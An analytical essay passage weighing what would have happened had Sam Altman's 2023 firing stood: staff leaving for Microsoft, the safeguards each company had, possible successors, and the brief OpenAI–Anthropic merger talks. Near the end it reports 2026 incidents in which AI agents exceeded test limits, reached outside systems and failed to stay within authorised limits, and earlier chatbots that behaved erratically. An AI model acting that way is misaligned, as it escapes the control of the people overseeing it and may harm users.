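Murati has made the strongest claim that OpenAI would have collapsed. According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), she told a Bloomberg conference in June 2026 that the company would probably have fallen apart if she had not acted quickly. The Next Web's *Mira Murati resurfaces after 18 months with a warning about AI governance* quotes her as saying "imploded". She had testified to much the same in Musk's case, where she also voiced concerns about Altman's leadership.

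Her account credits her with saving OpenAI, so she has a reason to overstate the danger. But she now runs a competing company, Thinking Machines Lab, and avoided the question when her interviewer asked whether she still trusted Altman. She has little to gain from making him look indispensable. More importantly, her claim is about what would have happened if she had done nothing. It is weak evidence about a lasting removal, in which she might have done the opposite of what she did and used her standing with the staff to persuade them to stay.

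Sutskever changed sides because he feared that OpenAI would be destroyed, and at the trial he called his reversal "a Hail Mary", according to Piedmont Exedra. Heath reports that he held vested shares worth about $4 billion at the time. Sutskever said in his deposition that he had not been worried about losing them, and his vote for the firing despite that stake supports his account. But he also recalled a meeting at which OpenAI's executives told the directors that the company would be destroyed unless Altman returned. His fear came at least partly from them, so his forecast was not independent of theirs.

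"I was very concerned [they] were going to leave en masse," Nadella testified about OpenAI's staff. That concern gave him an innocent explanation for the job offers, and Microsoft had a lot at stake. Musk accused it of helping to betray a charity, and its share of OpenAI was worth an estimated $135 billion, according to Gulf News. Nadella's texts from November 2023, sent before Musk sued, confirm that he quickly made a plan to hire the staff, but not his guess about how many would have accepted.

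Toner had a different reason from Nadella's to shade her account, since she and her fellow directors look less careless for having lost if Microsoft's offer made the threat irresistible. Yet both say the directors faced a serious prospect of mass departure. I put most weight on that agreement and on the texts, and less on anyone's prediction of total collapse.

### What could have broken the chain

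In the model above, the board needed to lower the number of departures that people expected or raise the value of staying. Senior staff could have lowered the expected departures. The directors told Murati of their decision only the night before, and Toner later testified that Murati had waited to see which way the wind was blowing without realising that she herself was the wind, as 凤凰网科技 reports. Murati, the interim chief executive, and Sutskever, the chief scientist, both ended up signing the letter. If they had instead told staff why they thought Altman should go, hesitant employees would have had reason to expect fewer departures. This might not have worked, because the staff could have turned on them too. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, which summarises a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, says that the directors failed to persuade both executives and employees.

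A successor ready to start would have given the staff more reason to stay. By Monday they had their third chief executive in four days, and the newest, Shear, came from outside. Murati has since said she would have pushed for a better transition plan and more information, according to The Next Web. A permanent leader with some support among the researchers could have told them what OpenAI would work on next and reassured investors that the company would survive.

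The board would have found it harder to give assurances about the share sale, because it could not make the buyers, Thrive and its partners, pay the agreed price for a company in turmoil. The directors could have promised to support the sale and asked Thrive for a revised offer. Even at half the price, OpenAI would have been worth $43 billion, well above its valuation in April. Some employees would have chosen a sale at that price over a verbal promise from Microsoft.

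The board would have had to act quickly. Microsoft had its papers ready about 32 hours after the firing, and Nadella announced publicly on Sunday night that he would hire Altman and members of his team. The later the board reassured employees, the more of them would have had to choose between its reassurances and Microsoft's open offer.

### Other groups that followed a leader

In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI start-up Inflection, including its chief executive, Mustafa Suleyman. The hires show that Microsoft was willing to take on nearly all of an AI developer's staff without buying the company, and that AI researchers would move together, both of which were in some doubt in November 2023.

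The comparison with Inflection is weaker on whether OpenAI's staff would have left, which is the main question here. Inflection was a far smaller company, and it cooperated, licensing its technology to Microsoft and finding a new line of business. Its staff did not have to defy their board. OpenAI's employees would have been leaving against their directors' wishes, a share sale at an $86 billion valuation would have collapsed, and they might have faced a legal fight. On the other hand, they had more reason to go than Inflection's staff did, since their company was in crisis. Inflection makes me more confident that Microsoft could have carried out its plan, but I can't use it to estimate what percentage of OpenAI's staff would have left.

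Anthropic's founders left OpenAI over concerns about safety, as Fortune (2024) recounts, and OpenAI carried on without them. This suggests that researchers will follow trusted colleagues to a new company, but that a group can leave to start one without everyone else following. In 2023, however, Microsoft had offered jobs to all of OpenAI's staff.

Departures from Murati's own company suggest that loyalty to a leader may not last. Thinking Machines raised $2 billion, yet its co-founders Barret Zoph and Luke Metz returned to OpenAI in January 2026 with Sam Schoenholz, a member of the founding team. Five other founding members joined Meta, reportedly for pay packages of up to nine figures, according to The Next Web. Even if most of OpenAI's staff had followed Altman to Microsoft, some might have left within a year or two.

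### How many would have gone

At most 97 percent of staff, the share who signed the letter, would have left, and the real number would almost certainly have been lower because some signed under pressure or never meant to go. Counting only the handful who resigned on the first night gives too low an estimate, since it leaves out everyone who was waiting to see whether Altman would come back.

Any estimate between those limits is a judgement. If the directors had held firm, won over some senior staff and rescued part of the share sale, perhaps a third of the employees would still have left over the following months. If the sale had collapsed and Microsoft had put its promises in writing, nine in ten could have left. I think more than half would probably have left, because the board had secured neither the senior staff nor the share sale when it acted and had very little time to do so.

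Not everyone who left would have gone to Microsoft, because some would have chosen other employers or new start-ups, and some disliked Microsoft. An estimate of between a quarter and three quarters of the staff seems defensible, with roughly even odds that most of them would have ended up there. The damage to OpenAI would have been greater than the number of departures suggests, because the people with the best offers elsewhere were likely to be the ones it needed most. OpenAI might have kept 300 employees and still been unable to train its next model on schedule.

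## What safeguards and what speed the work would have had at Microsoft

Anyone who moved to Microsoft would have joined a company that already sold OpenAI's models, owned the computers OpenAI trained them on, and helped decide when they were ready for release. Microsoft therefore had a safety record by November 2023. The new subsidiary had not yet been incorporated, since its papers were waiting for the state office to open, so any account of how it would have run is an inference from how Microsoft ran the rest of its business.

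### Five safeguards compared

| Safeguard | OpenAI, November 2023 | Microsoft subsidiary (inferred) | By 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board bound to the mission | Could dismiss the chief executive | None; executives answer to shareholders | OpenAI's foundation owns 26 percent of the company |
| Promise to stand aside for a safer rival | In the charter, but Microsoft reportedly had a veto over mergers | None | Insiders doubt that the charter still guides OpenAI |
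| Caps on investors' returns | Yes | None | OpenAI has dropped them |
| Superalignment team | Four months old | Only if Microsoft set it up again | OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024 |
| Release review | A joint board with Microsoft, then Microsoft's own review | Microsoft's own review | Microsoft has added a framework for its most capable models |

The largest safeguard lost would have been the board. Microsoft would have chosen the subsidiary's directors and could have replaced them at will. According to Quartz, Nadella testified that the investment in OpenAI had been commercial from the start. He had no obvious reason to run a subsidiary on other terms. Altman had enough leverage that week to ask for a charter or a safety board, but Microsoft could later have withdrawn either one. Nadella could, however, have fired Altman without putting all of Microsoft at risk, though his reasons would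 probably have been commercial.

The charter's promise to stop competing with a safer rival was weaker than it looked. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, made that promise his main safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019. According to Tech Brew's summary of an investigation by *The New Yorker*, he discovered as the deal closed that Microsoft had received a veto over any merger with such a rival. If that is right, OpenAI's largest investor could already block such a merger four years before the firing. OpenAI could perhaps still have stopped competing without merging. A Microsoft subsidiary would have had no such commitment.

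The caps on returns were also loose. The $92 billion that Microsoft's president projected in January 2023 was about seven times the money invested. GeekWire reports that a footnote to his memo showed the figure rising 20 percent a year from 2025, which would roughly double it in four years. Caps that high matter only if AI becomes enormously profitable, but they were written for that case, so giving them up in 2023 would have been a real loss. OpenAI's 2025 restructuring removed Microsoft's cap anyway.

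Microsoft had offered jobs to everyone at OpenAI, so the Superalignment team could have moved there too. But a job offer does not guarantee computing power, which the team was short of even at OpenAI. Hetzner (2024), in *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*, reports that Leike resigned in May 2024 after concluding that management would not give his team the resources it had promised. OpenAI then disbanded the team. Compared with what actually happened, the team could have lost about six months of underfunded work by moving to Microsoft.

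### Who decided when a model was ready

Release review is the one safeguard that Microsoft already shared with OpenAI. Writing for the UK's AI Safety Summit weeks before the firing, Microsoft (2023) described a joint Deployment Safety Board, whose procedures the two companies had set up in 2021. They had agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review before a model's first release or its use in a product. Staff from both companies documented the risks they had found and tested, and the board reviewed GPT-4 in this way. Microsoft then separately reviewed each product built on the model.

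Microsoft had bypassed the joint board at least once, according to sworn testimony. Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026) reports that Rosie Campbell, who joined OpenAI in 2021 and worked on its AGI readiness team, testified in May 2026 that Microsoft had deployed GPT-4 in India through Bing before the board had evaluated the model. Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*, which draws on *The New Yorker*, dates the test to 2022 and adds that OpenAI had reportedly advised against it. Microsoft told Semafor in early 2023 that it had begun testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, "based on earlier models". This statement describes how the tests began, so it does not contradict Campbell, but it does not mention GPT-4's later use.

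OpenAI's leaders could not be relied on to uphold the joint board's role either. McCauley testified that Altman had falsely claimed that OpenAI's legal department had said GPT-4 Turbo could launch without the board's review. The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM’* places that launch in India too, apparently merging two incidents.

Still, in the Indian case a second company could object, and one of its former employees could testify about the case years later. If the staff had moved, the people building the model and the people approving it would all have worked for Microsoft. The joint board might still have existed, but without the independence that came from having two companies on it. This is an inference, though it follows almost directly from the move.

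Microsoft's own rules were designed mainly for products. The *Responsible AI Standard*, which Microsoft (2022) published that June, required a team to assess a system's likely effects on people and society, and get the assessment approved, before development started. The team also had to report sensitive uses to a central Office of Responsible AI and set criteria for release. If a system missed its criteria for human oversight, the team and its reviewers had to write a plan for managing the gap until they could close it. The rule did not explicitly forbid releasing the system in the meantime.

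In July 2023, Microsoft (2023) also promised tests for dangerous capabilities and summaries of the results for "key stakeholders". That autumn it was still building the capacity to have independent experts test powerful models it might train itself. It had not needed that capacity before, because its most advanced models came from OpenAI.

### Bing and the ethics team

The public saw Microsoft's release decisions most clearly in February 2023, when the company put an OpenAI model into Bing. In a two-hour conversation with the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose, the chatbot called itself Sydney and told him it loved him. Roose wrote that he was "deeply unsettled" (Mollman, 2023). Digital Trends' *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat’s unhinged responses* cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft about "inaccurate or bizarre" answers from the early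 model. Users in India appear to have used the same faulty chatbot months earlier (Fortune, 2023).

Microsoft tested Bing Chat before the launch. In its summit account, the company described numerous rounds of red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system misbehave, followed by a release to a limited group of users. Its safeguards included content filters and a limit on the length of conversations. Microsoft should have caught some of the problems sooner, because the model's developer had warned it and there had been trouble in an earlier test market, although a limited release is meant to catch such problems while few people are exposed to them. A year later, Microsoft's Copilot chatbot gave a data scientist mixed messages about whether to end his life. Fortune (2024) reports that the company blamed prompts written to defeat its safeguards, and that it strengthened its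 filters.

Microsoft was also cutting the staff who turned its AI principles into product design. Its ethics and society team shrank from about 30 people in 2020 to about seven after a reorganisation in October 2022, and Microsoft eliminated it in March 2023, according to Platformer's *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*. In a recording of a meeting after the reorganisation, John Montgomery, a corporate vice president, told the team that pressure from Nadella and Kevin Scott was "very very high" to get OpenAI's models to customers "at a very high speed". Microsoft replied that it had increased the number of people doing this work across its product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI. *Platformer* counted three remaining groups.

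Montgomery's remark matters more than the number of staff. Scott, the chief technology officer, was by Montgomery's account pressing for speed, and he also co-chaired the Responsible AI Council, where Microsoft's leaders settled difficult questions about AI. By contrast, OpenAI's three independent directors held no shares in the company and did not run its product launches.

### Microsoft's safeguards since 2023

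Microsoft published its first rules for the most capable models, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025), fifteen months after the firing. The framework covered three dangers: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; help with cyberattacks; and advanced autonomy, the ability to complete expert-level work without supervision. OpenAI was already drafting its own policy in October 2023. Staff who moved to Microsoft would presumably have brought those ideas, so Microsoft might have had a framework sooner.

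Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) is more demanding than the 2022 Standard. Staff screen models during training and again before deployment, and look more closely at any that show advanced abilities. They then rate each danger as low, medium, high or critical. Autonomy counts as high if a model can do several days of general work alone or nearly all coding tasks at an expert's level, and as critical if it can fully automate AI research at a fraction of the cost of human labour. Microsoft has to bring a model down to low or medium risk before releasing it. It promises to pause development and deployment if it finds a risk that it cannot sufficiently reduce.

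Microsoft's executive officers or their delegates make the final decision on release, subject to internal audit and oversight by the company's board, and no outsider has a vote. The 2026 version adds loss of control, meaning a model that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down, but Microsoft has not yet set thresholds for it and is still researching how to test for it. The Superalignment team was working on this problem in 2023.

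Microsoft has also rewritten the older Standard. According to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report*, the new version has separate rules for those who develop AI and those who deploy it, along with a central check before release. Microsoft had reviewed every flagship model added to its Azure OpenAI Service, according to the *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*. In November 2025 the company announced a superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman, who said that the team's systems would remain under human control.

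OpenAI's safeguards were weakening over the same period. In spring 2024, some of its safety staff felt pressured to rush testing of GPT-4o to meet a launch date, Sun Journal reports. The Microsoft outcome therefore looks less bad compared with what OpenAI became than with OpenAI as it was designed in 2023.

### Would the group have moved faster?

The LessWrong dispute over Microsoft's bureaucracy was mostly about temperament and office culture, while evidence from the trial shows more about computing power. Nadella called investing in OpenAI a "one-way door", according to GeekWire. Microsoft could not build separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI, so it diverted scarce computing power from its own AI teams.

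If OpenAI's staff had moved to Microsoft, it would have had both the machines and the people who knew how to train large models on them. This suggests that the work would have been interrupted only briefly. But whatever remained of OpenAI would still have had contracts for computing power, which Microsoft would have had to honour or contest. Honouring them could have left Microsoft supplying two groups again, the expense Nadella had wanted to avoid.

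Microsoft's licence would also have shortened the restart. Nadella testified that he had wanted access to the intellectual property the partnership produced, and with it the group would probably not have had to start again from published research. It is less clear how much of OpenAI's unfinished work the group could have used, and the nonprofit board would have had strong reason to contest that use in court. Microsoft's licence now runs to 2032 and is no longer exclusive.

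The licence did not cover AGI, and this limit mattered for safety. OpenAI's board decided when the company had reached AGI, which was to benefit the nonprofit and humanity. But a model built from scratch by Microsoft's own employees would presumably have fallen outside that arrangement, so a declaration by the board that OpenAI had reached AGI would not have affected anything the subsidiary had made.

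LinkedIn and GitHub, which Microsoft largely left alone, are only partial guides to how independent the group would have been. Neither began as a lab that needed huge amounts of Microsoft's computing power to make progress. Even with its own offices and software, Altman's group might still have had to compete for chips with Azure's customers and Microsoft's other AI teams.

Microsoft's record with its own models since 2024 is only weak evidence that the work would have gone slowly there. Microsoft took on most of Inflection's staff in March 2024, and more than two years later it still relied on a licence to OpenAI's technology. The Next Web counts three in-house models that compete with OpenAI's, but launching a competing model does not show that it is as good. However, Microsoft had given OpenAI computing power that its own teams wanted, and it could sell OpenAI's models without building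 equally good ones. Both conditions would have changed if OpenAI's staff had come to Microsoft.

Both sides could also have been right at different times. Suppose the move cost the group d months, after which it worked r times as fast as it would have at OpenAI. It catches up after T months, where

r(T − d) = T, so T = rd/(r − 1).

If, to use invented numbers, the move to Microsoft had delayed the work by six months and then made it 25 percent faster, the work would have caught up with where it would have been at OpenAI after 30 months, in May 2026. With a 10 percent gain in speed it would have taken 66 months, and with no gain it would never have caught up. Whether someone worried about AI would have welcomed the move could therefore depend on whether they were worried about 2024 or 2030.

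The evidence is firmer on how quickly Microsoft would have released the group's work. The Indian test, the Bing launch and Montgomery's account of pressure from the company's leaders all show that Microsoft could release products quickly when its leaders wanted to. It had told investors that each percentage point of the search market it took from Google would be worth $2 billion a year. Research seems likely to have been delayed by some months, but there is little reason to expect that Microsoft would have been more patient about releases.

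### Liability, regulators and customers

The best reply to the worry about lost safeguards is that a listed company faces other pressures to be careful. Injured people can sue it, regulators watch it, and business customers leave if its products embarrass them. OpenAI faced these pressures too, so they would make up for lost safeguards only to the extent that they are stronger on Microsoft.

Liability would probably have given Microsoft more reason than OpenAI to prevent accidents. A company can't pay more in damages than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to prevent harm beyond that amount. Investors were about to value OpenAI at $86 billion, while Microsoft was worth more than $2 trillion, so lawsuits should deter Microsoft from a much wider range of accidents. Putting the work in a subsidiary could have weakened this effect, because courts don't normally make a parent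 company pay its subsidiary's debts. Microsoft would still have been exposed to lawsuits over products it sold itself.

Concern for its reputation clearly affects Microsoft's decisions, but does not always determine them. In 2022 its ethics team warned that Bing Image Creator, which makes pictures from text, could copy living artists' styles and damage Microsoft's brand. The team proposed blocking artists' names from prompts. Employees told *Platformer* that Microsoft launched the tool in test countries without blocking the names, while Microsoft said it had modified the tool to address the team's concerns.

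Regulation has influenced Microsoft's frontier framework, which now covers any model within the scope of the EU's AI Act or of the California and New York laws on advanced AI. Microsoft lists these rules among the reasons for its 2026 revision. In 2023 it supported licences for highly capable models, and UC Today's *The New Standard* names it among the companies that back government-led testing. But none of the three laws had passed by November 2023. Such laws also apply to OpenAI, so they make the choice of employer matter less but don't make Microsoft the safer one.

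All these pressures work best against harm that is easy to notice and trace to a product, such as a chatbot that encourages suicide. They work less well against a model that escapes human control, because the damage could exceed even Microsoft's assets and might come before anyone could sue. A board that could stop the work in advance was meant for that case. The reply is therefore mostly right about everyday harms, and Microsoft might even have been the more careful owner. For the extreme risks that most worried the board's supporters, the move would probably have weakened the safeguards on the group's work, though by less than OpenAI's charter suggests, because Microsoft already had so much influence over how OpenAI worked in practice.

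## What OpenAI would have done under another leader, or merged with Anthropic

If enough staff had stayed for OpenAI to carry on, the directors would have needed someone to run it. Over the weekend of the firing they turned to Murati and then to Shear, and they also talked to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. The safety gained if OpenAI survived under new leadership, which was g in the earlier break-even example, depends on what these people wanted and how free they would have been to act on it.

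### What the directors wanted

Toner has consistently denied that the board was trying to slow OpenAI's work. In December 2023 she told the Wall Street Journal that the goal was "to strengthen OpenAI and make it more able to achieve its mission", as Fortune (2023) reports. She said the problem was a lack of trust and had nothing to do with AI safety. Bret Taylor, who chaired the new board, also said that a review by the law firm WilmerHale had found that the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, according to Transformer's *Sam Altman was 'outright lying to the board', says former board member*. Toner and McCauley complained that OpenAI never gave its employees the report, so Taylor's summary is hard to check. Still, Taylor and Toner agreed on little else in this dispute, which makes her denial more believable.

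If she is right, Altman's lasting removal would have slowed OpenAI only if his successor had been more cautious than the board, or if the disruption itself had delayed the company's work.

But trust and safety are hard to separate here. In deposition extracts that Heath published, McCauley agreed that six incidents had contributed to the firing. Three concerned whether versions of GPT-4 had gone through the joint safety board, and a fourth was Altman's slowness in adding an AI safety expert to the nonprofit board. The other two were the unannounced launch of ChatGPT and a remark about Toner that Altman had allegedly falsely attributed to McCauley. The directors could honestly say that they did not object to OpenAI's pace while believing that Altman had misled them about the checks that were supposed to accompany it.

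If Altman's removal had lasted, the safest prediction is probably that the board would have filled its empty seat with an AI safety expert. Before the firing, OpenAI had considered Dan Hendrycks, Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt and Ajeya Cotra, all known for their work on AI safety. Toner testified that Altman had contributed to a deadlock over such an appointment and generally proposed people with a commercial start-up background. With Altman and Brockman off the board, three of the remaining four directors could have filled the seat, even without Sutskever, who had at one point supported asking Toner to leave, according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*. One more safety expert on the board might have asked about a missing safety review before a launch rather than months after it, but would not have rewritten OpenAI's plans.

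### Murati

Murati knew the technology and was familiar to the staff, so she had the best chance of holding the company together. She had also complained about Altman for longer than most people realised at the time. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) describes a written list of grievances she gave him in September 2022. She wrote that "constant panic" about projects and goals was causing chaos, and that OpenAI tried to do everything and do it fast. She also objected that the company's top goal was $100 million in revenue and that Altman did not think it mattered how they got there.

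Murati did not present these complaints as a case for caution. According to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026), she testified that her concerns were "completely management related" and that Altman's faults persisted after he came back. The faults she listed were that he took too long over decisions, avoided controversial ones and told people what they wanted to hear. Her wish for faster decisions does not suggest that she would have slowed the company down.

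Murati's text messages from 2022, reproduced by Heath, give a better idea of how she thought about competition. OpenAI's leaders had heard that Stability AI, a developer of open-source models, was about to release a model similar to one of OpenAI's. Murati wrote that rushing OpenAI's version out within weeks "at any cost" for that reason was "not in line at all with my motivations". But she also wanted to put OpenAI's technology in front of as many developers as possible, to keep its lead and reduce competition. She seems to have disliked panicky racing while still wanting to win, so under her OpenAI might have skipped some hurried launches without changing its overall direction.

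The larger problem is that Murati did not want the job on the board's terms. Toner testified that Murati would serve only if the board could "legitimize" its decision, and called her "strikingly unsupportive" for never telling her team that her conversations with the directors had helped lead to the firing. When the board replaced her with Shear, she described him to Altman as "rando twitch guy", and she was then the first person to sign the staff letter.

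Murati said she wanted Altman back because the directors had not followed a process anyone could trust. She also feared that OpenAI would fall apart, and that Monday she asked Nadella for a public statement of support so that researchers would not leave for Google DeepMind or Musk. Altman's removal could therefore have lasted under Murati only if she had chosen differently on the Friday. If she had, the staff would have been more likely to stay than under any other candidate, and OpenAI would probably have changed less.

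Mira Murati's company, Thinking Machines Lab, offers only a little more evidence of how she would have run OpenAI. Its first product, Tinker, launched in October 2025, lets outside developers and researchers adapt open models to their own purposes, which fits her 2022 wish to get tools to developers. But Thinking Machines didn't have ChatGPT's users to serve or Microsoft's investment to justify, as OpenAI did.

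### Shear

Shear looked like the successor most likely to slow OpenAI down. Four months before his appointment, he had put the chance of disaster from AI between five and fifty percent, according to Tech Newsday's *Twitch Co-Founder Emmett Shear Appointed as Interim CEO of OpenAI* (2023). Fox Business' *What to know about OpenAI's new interim CEO Emmett Shear* quotes his argument that such intelligence was "intrinsically dangerous" "because intelligence is power". Axios' *Who is Emmett Shear, OpenAI's new interim CEO after Altman's ouster* (2023) noted that he had publicly supported a "slowdown". He wrote in a post on X that September that if AI was moving at a speed of ten and a pause meant zero, he would aim for one or two.

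His first statement as chief executive contained nothing of the kind. NDTV's *OpenAI's New CEO Vows To Probe Sam Altman's Abrupt Exit, Reform Management* (2023) reports that he promised to hire an independent investigator within 30 days to look into the firing, to reform the management team, and to push for significant governance changes if the findings called for them. He also planned to keep making products like ChatGPT available. In the statement, which 21st Century Chronicle carried, he wrote that he was "not crazy enough" to take the job without the board's support for that.

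Shear may have softened his views, or he may have said what customers and rebellious employees needed to hear that day. Either way, an interim leader whose staff were signing a letter against him could not have announced an 80 or 90 percent cut in speed. If he had kept the job through the winter and won over the researchers, he might have been able to lengthen testing or delay a model. But the cut he wanted in September was for the whole field, and no chief executive could have delivered that alone.

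Shear's investigation might have mattered more than his views on pace. Even if the firing had held under him, there was a real chance that the investigation would have recommended reversing it. Sutskever's memo relied heavily on screenshots and stories from Murati. He testified that he had not checked them with several of the people they concerned, because it "didn't occur" to him. He also said that in hindsight he had not known whether Altman supported or opposed the safety review of GPT-4 Turbo, one of the directors' main examples. A competent investigator would have found these gaps within days, but might also have found evidence that filled them. A published report could have given employees the explanation they never got.

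Shear left after about 72 hours and said he was "deeply pleased" with the result (Taylor, 2023, *Emmett Shear lasted just 72 hours as Sam Altman's replacement*). In his post that night, he described the settlement as the path that did most for safety while doing right by everyone involved. His approval counts against the lasting removal because he had wanted AI to move at a fraction of its speed. However, he had helped negotiate the settlement, so he had some reason to praise it. More importantly, he was choosing among the options left on Tuesday, when most of the company was threatening to leave. His verdict suggests that he preferred Altman at OpenAI to Altman at Microsoft with most of the staff, but we can't infer from it what he would have preferred if the employees had accepted him.

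### The talks with Anthropic

Merging with Anthropic was the most radical option, but it had one practical advantage over the others. Anthropic's leaders would have brought their own research staff, which neither Murati nor Shear could offer.

Within days, Palazzolo's *Anthropic Goes It Alone* reported that OpenAI's board had raised a merger with Dario Amodei as part of an effort to persuade him to replace Altman. Sutskever gave a fuller and somewhat different account under oath on 1 October 2025. He recalled a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, but did not know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted her. He first heard of it from Toner on a call with the other directors, and was then on a second call with Amodei, his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, and at least one other person from Anthropic. He placed these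 events on the Saturday or possibly the Sunday, before the board settled on Shear.

Sutskever said that Anthropic's side was excited but raised practical obstacles, though he did not know what they were, and that the talks ended after an "extremely brief" discussion. He was "very unhappy" about the idea, while the other directors were "a lot more supportive", Toner most of all. Asked why he objected, he said only that he did not want OpenAI to merge with Anthropic.

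Toner disputed this as soon as the transcript became public. She wrote that she had not brought about the call with Anthropic, and she disagreed with his recollection that the other directors supported a merger, according to Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI's Bombshell Deposition*. In her own deposition, which the jury heard in May 2026, she confirmed that the board had discussed both a merger and making Amodei chief executive. "I thought it was an option worth considering among our set of difficult options," she said, according to a later part of *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Field and Lopatto, 2026).

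The two accounts are closer than they first look. A director who calls an option worth considering can easily seem supportive to a colleague who hates it. Toner's denial covers only her own role, so another director, an intermediary or Anthropic itself could still have made the first move. OpenAI's lawyer asked Sutskever about the merger shortly after asking about Toner's past association with Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism, and about its link to Daniela Amodei's husband, Holden Karnofsky. Sutskever said he knew only vaguely of her association, and nothing in his answers shows that it influenced her, although the order of the questions could suggest that she favoured a friendly rival.

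Marketing AI Institute guesses that the obstacles lay in the two companies' agreements with investors. No witness has confirmed this, but it is plausible. Amazon had agreed that September to invest up to $4 billion in Anthropic, and Google was another large investor. Microsoft, which competes with both, had invested billions in OpenAI and reportedly held a veto over some mergers. The directors had only a weekend to reconcile those interests, which would have taken lawyers months.

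Old quarrels would have made a merger harder still. According to Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*, both Amodeis had left senior jobs at OpenAI in 2020. Sutskever's memo accused Altman of neither accepting nor rejecting Dario Amodei's demand to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever told the lawyers he felt, overall, that Altman should have refused outright. The memo also claimed, citing Murati, that Altman had set her and Daniela Amodei against each other. So Dario Amodei would have taken over a company whose chief scientist thought his earlier demands unfair, and whose employees were about to demand the return of Brockman, whom he had wanted fired. Many employees would surely have left for Microsoft. Anthropic's researchers could have replaced some of them, but they would have had to learn OpenAI's systems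 while the people who knew those systems were leaving.

### One developer or two

People who worry about race dynamics have a reason to like the merger, since it would have turned two competitors into one. How much longer OpenAI could have paused as a result depends on how close its other rivals were because, as the LessWrong commenter argued about Facebook, a leader can pause only until its nearest rival catches up. Suppose OpenAI was *a* months ahead of Anthropic and *b* months ahead of Google. Without a merger, it could have paused for *a* or *b* months, whichever is smaller. With a merger, it could have paused for *b* months. The merger would therefore have added *b* − *a* months if Anthropic was the nearer rival, and nothing if Google was.

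A crude measure of a and b is how long each company took to release a model that it presented as a match for GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. Google released Gemini Ultra in February 2024, and Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus the following month, so b is about eleven months and a about twelve. By this measure, a merger in November 2023 would have gained no time, because Google would have caught up anyway. The measure ignores OpenAI's improvements to GPT-4 in the meantime, and a merged company might have pulled further ahead, but the benefit would still clearly have been smaller than "one less competitor" suggests.

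The case for the merger is stronger over the long term. Anthropic has since become one of OpenAI's closest competitors, and each now has to watch the other's releases. Merging in 2023 would have ended that rivalry while it was still small. The two safety teams could also have shared results and computing power without worrying about helping a competitor.

But a merger would also have exposed both companies' models to one management's mistakes. The directors had just learned how hard it was to remove a chief executive with a devoted staff, and they would have been handing a larger company to another founder who might have been even harder to dismiss. OpenAI would also have lost a competitor to be compared with. Anthropic published a policy tying its safeguards to its models' abilities in September 2023, and OpenAI published its own version in December. OpenAI had already been drafting one,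 so Anthropic was not the only cause, but employees and officials can more easily ask a company for a safeguard when a competitor already has it.

The merger would have produced too small a lead for the argument from race dynamics to justify it. Someone who trusted Amodei's judgement much more than Altman's could still have favoured it, but they would have been relying on one man's character, much as OpenAI's founders had once done.

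### Does it matter who is in charge?

Sutskever doubted that choosing a different leader would help. He had considered replacing Altman for at least a year before the firing, but by 2025 he thought that whoever ended up in charge of AGI would, with few exceptions, be very good at acquiring power. He testified that choosing among such people would be like choosing between politicians, and that a person one might call a saint would find it very hard to reach that position.

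The need for money narrows the choice further. O'Brien (2026), in *Could anything but profit steer AI?*, notes that Musk and Altman, who disagreed about nearly everything at the trial, agreed that building advanced AI would take enormous sums. For example, Murati complained in 2022 about a $100 million revenue goal, which Microsoft had made a condition of its next $10 billion, according to a filing by Musk's lawyers that Heath quotes. If that is true, any chief executive who wanted the money would have faced the same target, though Altman may have pursued it more enthusiastically than others would have.

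The conduct of AI companies in 2026 seems at first to support the sceptics. Under Altman, OpenAI stopped work more than once after its AI agents exceeded the limits of tests and reached outside systems. It paused part of its training for two weeks in the summer (Axios, 2026, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*), and in September the Associated Press reported a broader pause covering its latest models. It also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*).

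In February of the same year, Anthropic, under Amodei, dropped its written pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that it would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. That summer Anthropic disclosed test incidents of its own and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed a model over safety and security concerns (ETV Bharat, 2026, *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*). All three companies had held back some of their work, even though their leaders were very different.

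Counting pauses is a poor way to rank the leaders, because some pauses follow accidents, and a company that tests carefully may have less to stop. Anthropic's February decision concerned what it would do in future, while OpenAI's pauses responded to things that had already happened. Neither shows how much care the company took beforehand, which a different leader in 2023 might have changed.

There is a deeper difficulty too. Each company was reacting to an industry in which Altman had returned. Let c₁ and c₂ be the care that two rival developers take. Each depends on its own leader's preferences, a₁ or a₂, and on what the rival does, with k between 0 and 1 measuring how closely each follows the other:

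c₁ = a₁ + kc₂ and c₂ = a₂ + kc₁.

Subtracting one from the other gives c₁ − c₂ = (a₁ − a₂)/(1 + k).

If k = 0.5, replacing the first company's leader with someone whose a₁ is one unit higher raises that company's care by 1.33 units and its rival's by 0.67. Their total rises by 2 units, but the gap between them changes by only 0.67, so an outsider who compares the companies misses most of the effect. If two companies behave alike in 2026, an outsider therefore can't tell from comparing them whether leaders make no difference or one careless leader has lowered the standard for both.

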